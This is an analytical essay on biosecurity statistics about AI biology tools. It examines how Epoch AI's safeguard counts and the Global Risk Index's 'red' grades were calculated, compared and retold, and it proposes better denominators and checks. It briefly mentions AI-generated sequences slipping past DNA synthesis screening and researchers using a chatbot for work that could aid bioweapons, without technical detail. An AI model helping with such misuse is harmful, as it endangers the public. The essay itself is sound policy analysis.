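The 23% and the 61.5% also measure different things. Epoch's 23% concerns one part of a tool, across a broad list that a language model coded from papers. The Index's 61.5% concerns "full" openness among 13 tools that people assessed individually, partly for their availability. Their ratio therefore doesn't show that dangerous tools are nearly three times as open as ordinary ones.

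### Openness as a stand-in for missing safeguards

People understandably use openness as a rough proxy for missing safeguards, since it is easier to check. Anyone can usually find out in a few minutes whether a tool's weights are available for download. Learning what precautions its developer took may require reading a paper, a model card and a license, and then deciding which precautions count as safeguards.

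Open weights also rule out dependable screening, user checks and withdrawal of the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many of the remaining safeguards lack thorough testing. If a survey could record only one fact about each tool, whether its weights are public would be a reasonable choice.

A tool's openness does not show what its developer did before release. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, for example, have public weights, but their developers excluded some data from training. Such tools are rare, so someone who assumed that every open tool lacked a safeguard would seldom be wrong, but every mistake would misjudge a developer who took a precaution and shared their work.

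The assumption is less safe for the 13 red tools than for the database as a whole. A developer whose model has worrying capabilities has more reason than most to think about the training data, and a team that chooses tools for their capabilities may find more such developers. The opposite could also be true if leaving data out made some tools too weak for a red grade.

The reverse error, treating a closed tool as protected, is probably more common. At least nine interface-only tools in Epoch's database have no documented safeguard. A hosted tool can also be easier to misuse than a downloadable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers are adding chat interfaces to chemical and biological design software, which lets people without expertise operate it. There is little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use. A survey that equated availability with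 open weights would record a tool with a free, unmonitored chat page as restricted.

The 61.5% therefore doesn't show how many of the 13 red tools lack a safeguard. All eight fully open tools could have been trained on filtered data while the other five had no safeguards, or the reverse could be true. Both extremes are unlikely, but they fit the published figures.

The difference affects policy. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), an August 2026 RAND report called for protecting biological tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. A policymaker who reads "open" as "unprotected" may conclude that restricting access is the only remedy. If some of the open tools already leave out hazardous data, testing how well that works would be an easier first step, and researchers could keep using the tools.

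### The Risk Index Observatory

The Index is a snapshot, and a tool's openness can change suddenly. A developer may publish the weights six months after the paper, or replace a download link with a request form. RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, which is to be continuously updated, partly to follow such changes. The project page still describes the Observatory in the future tense, with automated searches for new tools to come "eventually".

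The plan is to publish summaries and charts on a public website and to share more detailed assessments only with trusted government users. This is a sensible way to avoid giving would-be attackers a list of useful tools, but most researchers still won't be able to check whether a particular tool deserved its grade or its "open" label.

Continuous updates would make the scoring rule more important. For example, one of the 15 amber tools might be available only through a website until its developer publishes everything. If the extra availability moved the tool to red, the number of red tools would rise from 13 to 14, and the open share would rise from 8 of 13 to 9 of 14, or 64%. A chart would show high-risk tools becoming more numerous and more open, although nobody had built anything new. It would fairly describe what a malicious user could obtain, but it would be misleading about progress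 in capabilities. Separate charts for capability and openness would avoid the confusion.

RAND still describes the project's calculator for developers as future work. It would estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and release plan. RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate.

Counting availability toward the score helps for this purpose, because a university group that has finished training a model can't easily change what the model can do but can still choose how to release it. The group could enter "weights public" and then "hosted, with user checks", and see how much the result changes. The estimate would depend on honest and well-informed answers, and developers may not know which of their model's abilities would worry a biosecurity specialist.

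The calculator could also affect the surveys. If a developer filled in the form, reported the result in the paper as a risk assessment and released the model unchanged, a coder who followed Epoch's codebook literally might record a "yes".

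## The share of tools with a safeguard

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share of biological AI tools with a safeguard at 3%, and Epoch AI's 2026 survey puts it at 3.2%. Both figures come from Epoch AI, which used different lists and definitions for each, so they are not two groups' independent estimates of the same thing.

### Where "3% of 375" comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites its reference 574, Villalobos and Atanasov's announcement of Epoch's 2025 dataset, for the figure. The announcement gives a slightly different figure of "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models.

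The 375 is probably a later count of the same dataset, which kept growing. An Epoch AI page about trends in computing power lists 361 models. Epoch AI's documentation lists 368 on June 1, 2025, and a newer version lists 383 on May 25, 2026. A total of 375 would fit between those dates, though no source confirms this.

Epoch's 2026 survey came out too late to be the source. A University of Virginia blog post, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), had discussed the international report by February 3, more than two weeks before the survey came out.

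Neither the announcement nor the international report gives the number of tools with a safeguard, but it must be small. Fewer than 3% of 361 models means at most ten, and fewer than 3% of 368 means at most 11. If the 3% is a rounded share of 375, the number is between 10 and 13. The statements are all consistent if ten or 11 tools had a safeguard. Counting four overlooked safeguards would have raised the share to about 4%.

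The international report's sentence also omits Villalobos and Atanasov's qualification that the most capable models "tend to have more safeguards", for which they give ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 as examples. They may mean that capable models are more likely to have at least one safeguard, or that each has several. If they mean the first, the share with a safeguard is higher than 3% among the tools that worry policymakers most.

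### Reconstructing the 2026 count

Epoch AI reports its 2026 results on safeguards as percentages. The counts in this section are inferred from those percentages, but very few other counts would round to the same figures.

Epoch AI's figure of 3.2% must mean that 38 of the 1,196 tools have a safeguard, because 37 would round to 3.1% and 39 to 3.3%. Epoch AI also reports that 95% of frontier LLMs have a safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other tools. These percentages would both fit if the database has 22 frontier LLMs, 21 of them with a safeguard, which leaves 17 of the other 1,174 tools (1.4%).

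The nearest alternative counts don't fit the percentages. If 20 of 21 frontier LLMs had a safeguard, 18 other tools would have one, and the share for other tools would round to 1.5%. If 22 of 23 frontier LLMs had one, the LLM share would round to 96%.

The percentages for each type of safeguard provide a separate check:

| Type of safeguard | Group with safeguards | Published share | Count that fits | Exact share |
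|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Post-training safety techniques | 17 biology-specific models | 65% | 11 | 64.7% |
| Filtered training data | 17 biology-specific models | 35% | 6 | 35.3% |
| Filtering during use | 17 biology-specific models | 6% | 1 | 5.9% |
| Filtering during use | 21 frontier LLMs | 95% | 20 | 95.2% |
| Access restrictions | 21 frontier LLMs | 62% | 13 | 61.9% |

All five fit. The percentages for biology-specific models are an especially good test because 17 is the only total below 31 that can produce all three. The three counts add up to 18, so at least one of the 17 models has more than one type of safeguard.

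Epoch reports that 21 of 22 frontier LLMs (95%) have at least one safeguard, and that 20 of those 21 (also 95%) filter requests or results.

The reconstruction assumes that Epoch AI rounded in the usual way and calculated every percentage from the same version of the database. Anyone with access to the restricted safeguard data could check the counts in a few minutes.

### The same data with other denominators

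A denominator is the set of tools of which a percentage is taken. The 38 tools with a safeguard are spread so unevenly that the choice of denominator matters more than almost anything else in the survey:

| Tools counted | With a safeguard | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All tools | 38 | 1,196 | 3.2% |
| Frontier LLMs | 21 | 22 | 95% |
| All tools except frontier LLMs | 17 | 1,174 | 1.4% |
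| Notable tools | 25 | 72 | 35% |
| Notable tools except frontier LLMs | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| Tools that aren't notable | 13 | 1,124 | 1.2% |

The last two rows assume that all 22 frontier LLMs are among the 72 notable tools. This is very likely, because a tool counts as notable if a prominent group made it. If one of the 21 LLMs with a safeguard were not on the notable list, 5 of the 51 other notable tools, or about 10%, would have a safeguard.

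Frontier LLMs make up less than 2% of the database but more than half of the tools with a safeguard, so the overall share of 3.2% depends heavily on how many of them the survey includes. If Epoch AI had listed twice as many, with safeguards equally common among them, the share would be 59 of 1,218, or 4.8%, without any change to the protein or DNA models. The companies that make frontier LLMs also release new versions often, so a survey that lists each version separately could show steady progress just because it includes more of them.

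The 1.4% figure is better for questions about specialized biological tools. A biosecurity official who wants to know whether academic groups take precautions learns little from the 3.2% average, which includes OpenAI and Google. That average is suitable only for describing the whole database and doesn't represent either part of it well.

The 35% for notable tools is even more of a mixture, since 21 of the 25 tools with a safeguard are frontier LLMs. It therefore doesn't show that developers of prominent biological tools often take precautions. Among the other 50 notable tools, only about four have a safeguard, presumably including Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

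The 8% rate among notable tools is several times the 1.2% rate among other tools. Well-known groups may be more careful, or may expect reviewers and journalists to ask about misuse. They may also just write longer papers, with room for a paragraph on safety. Part of the gap could come from the closer review that notable tools received. The 8% is a rough figure because it represents only four tools, and one more would make it 10%.

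### The share among tools able to do serious harm

The most useful denominator would be the tools that could substantially help someone cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that biological tools don't all carry the same risk and that many analytic tools are not the main concern. A percentage of all tools gives every missing safeguard equal weight, even though one might be a serious problem on a tool that could help someone make a virus spread more easily and hardly a problem on a tool that predicts how well an enzyme tolerates heat.

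Some developers argue that their tools need no safeguard. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) introduces a model that learns from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. In a checklist attached to the paper, the developers answer "N/A" to a question about safeguards, explaining that their work involves no "high-risk generative modeling or biological sequence design". This answer is reasonable, but Epoch's codebook has no equivalent option, so a coder would enter "None described", the same entry as for a dangerous tool whose developer did nothing.

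If half of the 1,174 biology-specific tools were harmless in this way and none of those had a safeguard, leaving them out would double the share from 1.4% to 2.9%. But a survey shouldn't rely on each developer's word alone, since the developer of a riskier tool could also write "N/A". Somebody independent would have to decide which tools to leave out.

The published 1.4% is the share of all 1,174 tools that have a safeguard, and the share among dangerous tools could be very different. Suppose 100 of the tools could help cause serious harm. The share of those with a safeguard could be anywhere from zero to 17%, depending on how many of the 17 safeguarded tools are among them.

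Villalobos and Atanasov's remark about capable models suggests that safeguards are more common among dangerous tools than among tools overall. This is weak evidence, because the most capable tools aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A small tool that does one worrying task with a particular family of viruses may be less capable overall than ESM3 and far less well known, and its developers may never have spoken to a biosecurity specialist.

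Nobody has published this share. The Global Risk Index graded tools but doesn't appear to have recorded their safeguards. Epoch AI recorded safeguards without grading the tools, and outsiders can't match its records to the Index's.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience know which 13 tools they graded red, and Epoch AI has a method for recording safeguards, so the organizations could count how many of the 13 have a documented safeguard. Some of the tools may be too old for the 2026 database, but reading 13 papers and their accompanying pages would take a day or two. RAND already plans to publish high-level summaries from its Risk Index Observatory, which could include a line such as "four of 13 have a documented safeguard" without naming any tool.

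Epoch AI could provide a rougher answer by publishing the share for each category, though a category includes harmless tools as well as worrying ones. The obvious place to start would be the prediction of pathogen properties, which its codebook marks as a high priority for biosecurity. Publishing these shares carries a risk, however, because the names and categories of the tools are public, and a share of 0% would reveal that every tool in the category lacks a documented safeguard. A count for the 13 red tools wouldn't create this problem as long as their names remain private.

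### Safeguards that the survey missed

Epoch manually checked the reported safeguards and the 72 notable tools, but not the other tools for which the language model had found no safeguards. The check therefore removed false reports of safeguards but left most missed safeguards uncounted. Missed safeguards can only make the published share too low.

For example, a team might mention in an appendix that it removed toxin sequences before training its model. If the language model missed this sentence, it would enter "None described", and no researcher would have a reason to recheck the paper.

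Checking the positive entries first made sense because, when safeguards are this rare, a few false positives can badly distort the result. If the language model had wrongly marked 2% of the 1,158 tools without a safeguard as having one, it would have added 23 false entries to the 38 real ones and raised the share to 5.1%.

But of the 1,158 tools with no recorded safeguard, only the 47 notable ones had a full review. The language model alone checked the other 1,111, which make up about 93% of the database. If it missed a safeguard in just 1% of them, 11 more tools have one, and the true share is 4.1%.

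A simple correction is possible if someone knows how often the survey detects a safeguard that a paper describes:

true share = observed share ÷ fraction of safeguards detected

If the 38 safeguards found in the survey are 80% of those documented, the real total is about 48 and the corrected share is 3.2% ÷ 0.8 = 4.0%. If they are only half, the corrected share is 3.2% ÷ 0.5 = 6.4%. This correction assumes that no false reports remain, which is roughly true because of the manual check.

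The formula probably corrects too much, because it assumes that the survey was equally likely to miss a safeguard on any tool. Researchers had already read the papers behind the 72 notable tools, including the frontier LLMs, and should have found nearly all the safeguards there. A better estimate keeps those 25 tools as they are and applies the correction only to the other 13:

| Safeguards detected | Simple correction, all tools | Correction for unreviewed tools only, all tools | The same, without frontier LLMs |
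|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 16% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

The last row shows how poor detection would have to be for the true share to reach 10%. The language model would have had to miss about 82 of the 95 safeguards among the less prominent tools, or six in every seven. That seems unlikely for a model that had the full paper and a detailed list of what to look for. A detection rate between 50% and 100% is more plausible, though this is a guess, because Epoch AI doesn't report the rate.

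Epoch AI may already have the data to estimate what share of safeguards the language model finds. Its researchers verified or corrected every field for the notable tools, so they could count how many of the 25 safeguards the model had found by itself. The result might be too optimistic for the rest of the database, because a frontier LLM usually comes with a long document on safety, where a safeguard is easier to find than in one sentence of an academic paper.

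A better test would be to read a random sample of 300 of the 1,111 unreviewed papers by hand. If researchers found no missed safeguards, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unreviewed papers had one, which would put the true share of tools with a safeguard at 4.1% or less. If they found six, the estimate would be about 22 missed safeguards in all 1,111 papers and a true share of about 5%.

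None of these corrections covers precautions that the paper never mentions or that the codebook has no type for. The definition excludes these precautions, so a more careful reader of the same papers would miss them too.

### Why 3% and 3.2% are not a trend

The two figures don't show that safeguards stayed equally rare, because the differences between the surveys push the comparison in both directions:

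| Difference | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The 2026 survey includes frontier LLMs, and the 2025 dataset accepts only models trained directly on biological data | Raises the 2026 figure |
| The 2025 dataset systematically covers models from 2020 onward, and the 2026 survey covers releases since about September 2024 | Probably lowers the 2025 figure |
| The 2025 dataset gives priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact | Probably raises the 2025 figure |
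| The 2025 definition counts risk evaluations, and the 2026 figure very likely doesn't | Raises the 2025 figure or leaves it unchanged |

Including frontier LLMs has the largest calculable effect on the share. According to Epoch AI's documentation, a model belongs in the 2025 dataset only if its developers trained it "directly and explicitly" on biological data such as sequences or molecular structures. This rule probably excludes general-purpose chatbots, so the closest match for the 2025 figure is the 1.4% for tools other than frontier LLMs.

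Saying that the share halved within a year, from nearly 3% to 1.4%, would be just as unjustified. The 2025 dataset favored prominent models, which have more safeguards, and counted evaluations as safeguards. The 2026 survey deliberately included hundreds of obscure tools. The number of biology-specific tools with safeguards rose from ten or 11 to 17 while their share fell, mostly because Epoch AI examined a list three times as long.

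Release dates affect the share because concern about misuse is fairly recent. A group that published a protein model in 2020 would seldom have had a reason to write about biosecurity. Epoch AI included models from before 2020 only if their significance was established. These older models stay in the 2025 denominator, so the share in that dataset would rise slowly even if every new developer adopted a safeguard.

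A model released in late 2024 could appear in both lists, so some safeguards may have counted toward both percentages.

It is also unclear how coders recorded safeguards in 2025, because Epoch's documentation explains about 30 fields but not that one. The coders may have been more or less thorough than the language model used in 2026, and a difference in thoroughness would look the same in the data as a change in developers' behavior.

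Even without these problems, the surveys would include too few tools to show a modest change. If the true share were 3% in both years, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to two percentage points in either direction between random samples of 368 and 1,196 tools. The observed difference is a few tenths of a point.

A valid comparison over time would apply one codebook to tools from different years and exclude frontier LLMs. Epoch AI has published the prompts from 2026, and all but one of the 368 models in the 2025 dataset had a link to a paper or other source. A team could run the same prompts on those sources, have people check a sample of the negative answers, and sort the results by release date. Only 17 safeguarded biology-specific tools have been released since September 2024, roughly one a month, so the team would need several more years of releases to detect anything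 but a large change.

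## The step from few safeguards to high risk

Many readers take the low count of safeguards as evidence of a large danger. They rarely write the argument out, but it depends on four claims:

1. The listed tools could contribute to serious harm.
2. A tool whose paper describes no safeguard has none.
3. Safeguards on the tools would reduce the harm.
4. No other control does the job.

If all four assumptions are true, the 97% of tools without a documented safeguard are a large unprotected risk. The surveys provide evidence only about what papers describe, so the rest of the argument needs evidence about what the tools can do, who could use them and what else would hinder an attacker.

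### What the tools could contribute

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research on how AI might increase biological risk, either through LLMs that help with information and planning or through specialized tools that help design something harmful. They found the studies "nascent", often speculative, and limited in their methods. They knew of no case in which someone had misused a specialized tool to cause real-world harm.

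They also give reasons to doubt that the tools are currently useful for misuse. For example, several studies found that AlphaFold's predicted structures worked less well than laboratory-measured ones in drug-discovery software. Using such tools takes expertise, and physically making a design takes materials, a laboratory and practical know-how that people seldom write down. Peppin and colleagues conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but add that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

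The tools' poor results in drug discovery are good evidence that they were unreliable in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that they were harmless, because those results don't measure how useful a tool would be for something else. The lack of known misuse is hard to interpret because nobody sees what people do with a tool on their own computers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic could find these cases because Claude runs on the company's own systems.

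Later demonstrations have weakened the skeptical case. Researchers have used genomic models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe this as a shift from designing isolated parts to designing viable biological systems. They also point out that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in tests. Experts ran the demonstrations in well-equipped laboratories, so the results don't show what a less skilled person could do.

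Most studies that test less skilled people are about LLMs. Chan and colleagues cite a randomized study of 153 participants in which access to LLMs did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. In another study, where all the tasks were done on a computer, novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The best evidence that AI helps ordinary users is therefore about the group in which 95% of tools have a safeguard. There is much less evidence of any kind about the other 1,174 tools in Epoch AI's 2026 survey.

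The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 notes that most evaluations test one tool at a time, though a real project might use several, so it is unclear whether these evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also addresses how far biosecurity evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk. A count of safeguards is even further from such an estimate, because it doesn't measure what the tools can do.

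I think a few of the listed tools could probably help a skilled person do serious harm. Most of them very probably could not, since the list includes hundreds of tools for tasks such as finding binding sites on enzymes.

### Safeguards that papers don't mention

A tool whose paper describes no safeguard may still have one, but assuming it has none is accurate enough for the argument. Even if one in ten of the 1,158 tools recorded as having no safeguard actually had one, the share with a safeguard would rise only to about 13%.

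The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* uses a separate "Not reported" value in some fields, for instance when outsiders can't tell whether users must pay for a tool. A safeguards column could use the same value.

### What a safeguard would change

A safeguard can prevent harm only if the tool could cause it, and how much harm the safeguard prevents depends partly on what else the user could turn to.

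Suppose five websites offer equally good protein design and none screens its results. If one site adds a filter, the share with a safeguard rises from 0% to 20%, but a person blocked there can use any of the other four. If the rest add filters one by one, the fifth filter, which raises the share from 80% to 100%, adds the most protection. The earlier filters still have some value, because a novice may not know about the other sites or may give up.

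The percentage of tools with safeguards can change without a similar change in protection. A safeguard on one tool with no good substitute could matter more than safeguards on 50 ordinary tools, at least until someone releases a comparable one. So could a safeguard on a base model that dozens of groups fine-tune, if the safeguard persists after fine-tuning.

### Controls outside the tool

Peppin and colleagues recommend studying the whole "biorisk chain", which runs from a person's intention and idea, through biological data such as a genome, to making, testing and releasing a harmful agent. AI tools mostly affect the early steps, and other controls apply to the later ones.

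Some invented numbers show how the steps interact. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of producing a workable design, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of making the agent and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. The chance of success is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

A tool that doubles the chance of a workable design doubles the whole risk, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A control that halves the chance of getting the materials brings the risk back to 1 in 1,000. On these numbers, a government could offset the effect of an unprotected tool without changing the tool.

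But the steps aren't always independent, since a design tool can also weaken a later control. Zakaria reports that some AI-generated sequences got past the screening programs of companies that make DNA, which led to work on better detection.

Several controls apply no matter which tool an attacker used. According to Axios, the nine measures in RAND's August 2026 report include disrupting access to materials and detecting threats early. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack on a well-prepared population would achieve less. The *International AI Safety Report* adds cleaner indoor air, antivirals that work against many viruses, and better laboratory security. These would also help against natural outbreaks, which is a strong practical reason to adopt them.

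These controls do not appear to be enough. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls current US measures "ill-equipped" to prevent AI-enabled biological threats and says no single intervention is sufficient. Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents relevant to protein engineering tools. None creates an enforceable requirement that applies to an AI-generated protein design before someone makes the protein. Their work was a quick hackathon project without independent legal review, but it fits the general pattern that existing rules cover physical materials and defined kinds of research.

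Other controls prevent some misuse, though nobody has measured how much, so the claim that none of them do is too strong.

### Protecting a few tools or all of them

If only some tools are dangerous, safeguards could focus on those. SecureBio argues that most use of AI in biology is legitimate and that only "a narrow slice" of hazardous information and capabilities needs securing. Chan and colleagues also want evaluations to prioritize capabilities associated with large-scale harm. User checks and safety tests cost money that most university groups don't have, and requiring them for a tool that predicts heat stability would slow useful research for almost no benefit.

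The dangerous tools are hard to identify. For chatbots, regilators have used the amount of computing power in training as a rough guide to capability. GovAI considers it an open question whether this works for biological tools. Epoch AI doubts that computing power is the main limit on their capabilities, and thinks it may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. Peppin and colleagues point out that if a "biological model" is defined by the share of biological data in its training, a developer could easily manipulate that share.

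Risk can also come from combining technologies. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to frontier AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing together, each of which is useful by itself. A tool that looks unimportant alone could add to the risk once an AI agent connects it to others.

These problems support a default that applies to every tool. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article in *Science*, argues that voluntary risk assessment won't be enough for biological models, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack biosecurity expertise, and there is no standard way to assess the risk. It points out that society likewise doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary agreements to protect human research subjects or to keep work with live Ebola virus safe.

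That is an argument for checking tools by default, which is much less burdensome than restricting them by default. A developer could answer a few questions before release, and someone with biosecurity training could review the few tools whose answers raise concern. Burdensome safeguards would then apply only to tools that need them. I find this more convincing than either extreme, though it depends on the questions being good enough to catch an unusual tool.

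Under such a system, the share of tools with a safeguard could reasonably stay low. If 60 of the 1,196 tools in Epoch's survey needed protection and all 60 had it, the share would be 5%, compared with 3.2% today. The share with a documented risk assessment, now 2.5% overall and about 1% for biology-specific tools, would rise to nearly 100%. For anyone worried about how the field handles risk, these low assessment rates are more troubling than the count of safeguards, because they suggest that developers seldom document any check on whether a safeguard is needed.

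### How the figures changed in retelling

Later sources have repeated the numbers more accurately than the wording around them. This table traces the wording about safeguards from Epoch's first survey onward. It includes a University of Virginia blog post and a briefing by Aryamehr Fattahi for the British institute BISI. The briefing's title also begins *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Source | Date | Wording |
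|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atanasov | 2025 | "fewer than 3% of models have any such safeguards" |
| *International AI Safety Report* | February 3, 2026 | 3% had "any form of safeguards" |
| *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* | February 3, 2026 | 3% have "any safeguards at all" |
| Fattahi | February 4, 2026 | 3% have "any safeguards whatsoever" |
| Epoch AI | February 20, 2026 | 3.2% have "any documented safeguards" |

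The summaries dropped the word "such", which referred back to the survey's four examples of safeguards. "Whatsoever" implies that somebody looked for every possible precaution. The summaries didn't drop "documented", because Villalobos and Atanasov hadn't used it. That word appeared only in Epoch's second survey, which came out after the summaries.

The summaries also made it easier to confuse two studies. The *International AI Safety Report* introduces the Global Risk Index as "one recent study" and Epoch's dataset as "another study". Fattahi and the blog post put the figures side by side without saying that they come from different studies. Both give Epoch's total of 375 but, like the international report, omit the Index's total of 57 tools, so a reader could easily apply every percentage to the 375. That would give about 86 tools with high misuse potential, 53 of them fully open source,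 instead of the correct 13 and eight.

Other small changes add to the impression of danger. The blog post's statement that 23% of the best tools "now" have high misuse potential suggests a rise, but the Index had no earlier figure to compare it with. The post also states that most biological tools are already open-weight, which Epoch's later data neither confirm nor rule out. In a list of main findings, Fattahi shortens "high misuse potential" to "misuse potential", which would fit far more than 23% of biological tools.

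Sources describe the 13 tools with the Index's highest grade in different ways. Zakaria's slides label the grade "Recommended action", and RAND calls it "high concern". The *International AI Safety Report* describes the tools as having "high misuse potential", and Chan and colleagues call them "potentially dangerous". "Recommended action" refers to what governments should do next, while "potentially dangerous" describes the tools themselves.

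None of these summaries contains the claim that 61.5% of dangerous tools lack safeguards, but the placement of the figures encourages readers to infer it. A more careful sentence would be: "In one survey, 3.2% of 1,196 tools had a documented safeguard; in a separate assessment, 8 of the 13 tools graded most concerning were fully open source."

### What secrecy protects

Epoch AI shares its safeguard data only with people who have "a legitimate interest", and the Global Risk Index doesn't name the tools it assesses. Both choices avoid giving a guide to people planning harm, but they don't offer the same level of protection.

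Hiding whether a tool has a safeguard protects little. Only 17 of the 1,174 biology-specific tools have a documented safeguard, so someone who guessed "no" every time would be wrong only 17 times. Anyone can also read the paper. There is a better reason to redact the detailed notes, because a description of what a developer removed or tested could draw attention to a hazard.

The Index's grades are far more sensitive because experts spent time working out which tools would be most useful for misuse, and a list of names would reveal what they found. A list that also showed which of those tools lack safeguards would be even worse, and I can't see a public benefit that would justify publishing it.

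However, secrecy can hinder other research. Manlangit and colleagues needed a list of protein engineering tools but couldn't use the Index's, so they built a substitute from Epoch's data. They started with 361 tools and linked 103 of them to a country. Their policy conclusions may still hold, but nobody can tell how closely their list resembles the one they wanted.

Mistakes are also harder to correct, because a developer whose safeguard Epoch missed can't see the error in the public file. Epoch could privately send developers their own entries and ask for corrections. Some developers would claim precautions they couldn't prove, so a separate "reported by developer" value would be sensible.

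Vetted access is the most obvious compromise, and Epoch already offers a form of it. It would be more useful if Epoch published its criteria for granting access and let recipients report how many errors they found, without naming the tools. Government users will see the detailed assessments from RAND's observatory. RAND could also show them to a few independent academics, which would allow outside checks at little extra risk.

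Deleting the tools' names from the safeguard data wouldn't keep the tools anonymous. Epoch's language model had to support its answers with exact quotations, and anyone could identify a paper by searching for a quoted sentence.

Independently recoding a sample avoids this problem. An outside team could receive the 38 papers with a recorded safeguard mixed with 200 others, without knowing which were which, and code them all under Epoch's definition. A third party would compare the two sets of codes and publish only four totals: the number of papers coded as having a safeguard both times, neither time, only the first time, and only the second time.

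The sample needs plenty of positive cases, because simple agreement is misleading when safeguards are rare. Suppose two coders read 100 randomly chosen papers. Each finds three safeguards, but they agree on only one of them. They give the same answer for 96 papers, which sounds excellent, although they would agree on about 94 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

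κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.31 is poor. Because the mixed sample would contain a far higher proportion of safeguards than the database, the team would have to reweight its results before estimating the overall share.

Two teams could privately grade the same tools for the Index and publish how often they agreed. RAND could also publish a full worked score for an invented tool, so that outsiders could see how much capabilities, maturity and availability each contribute to the score without learning anything about a real tool.
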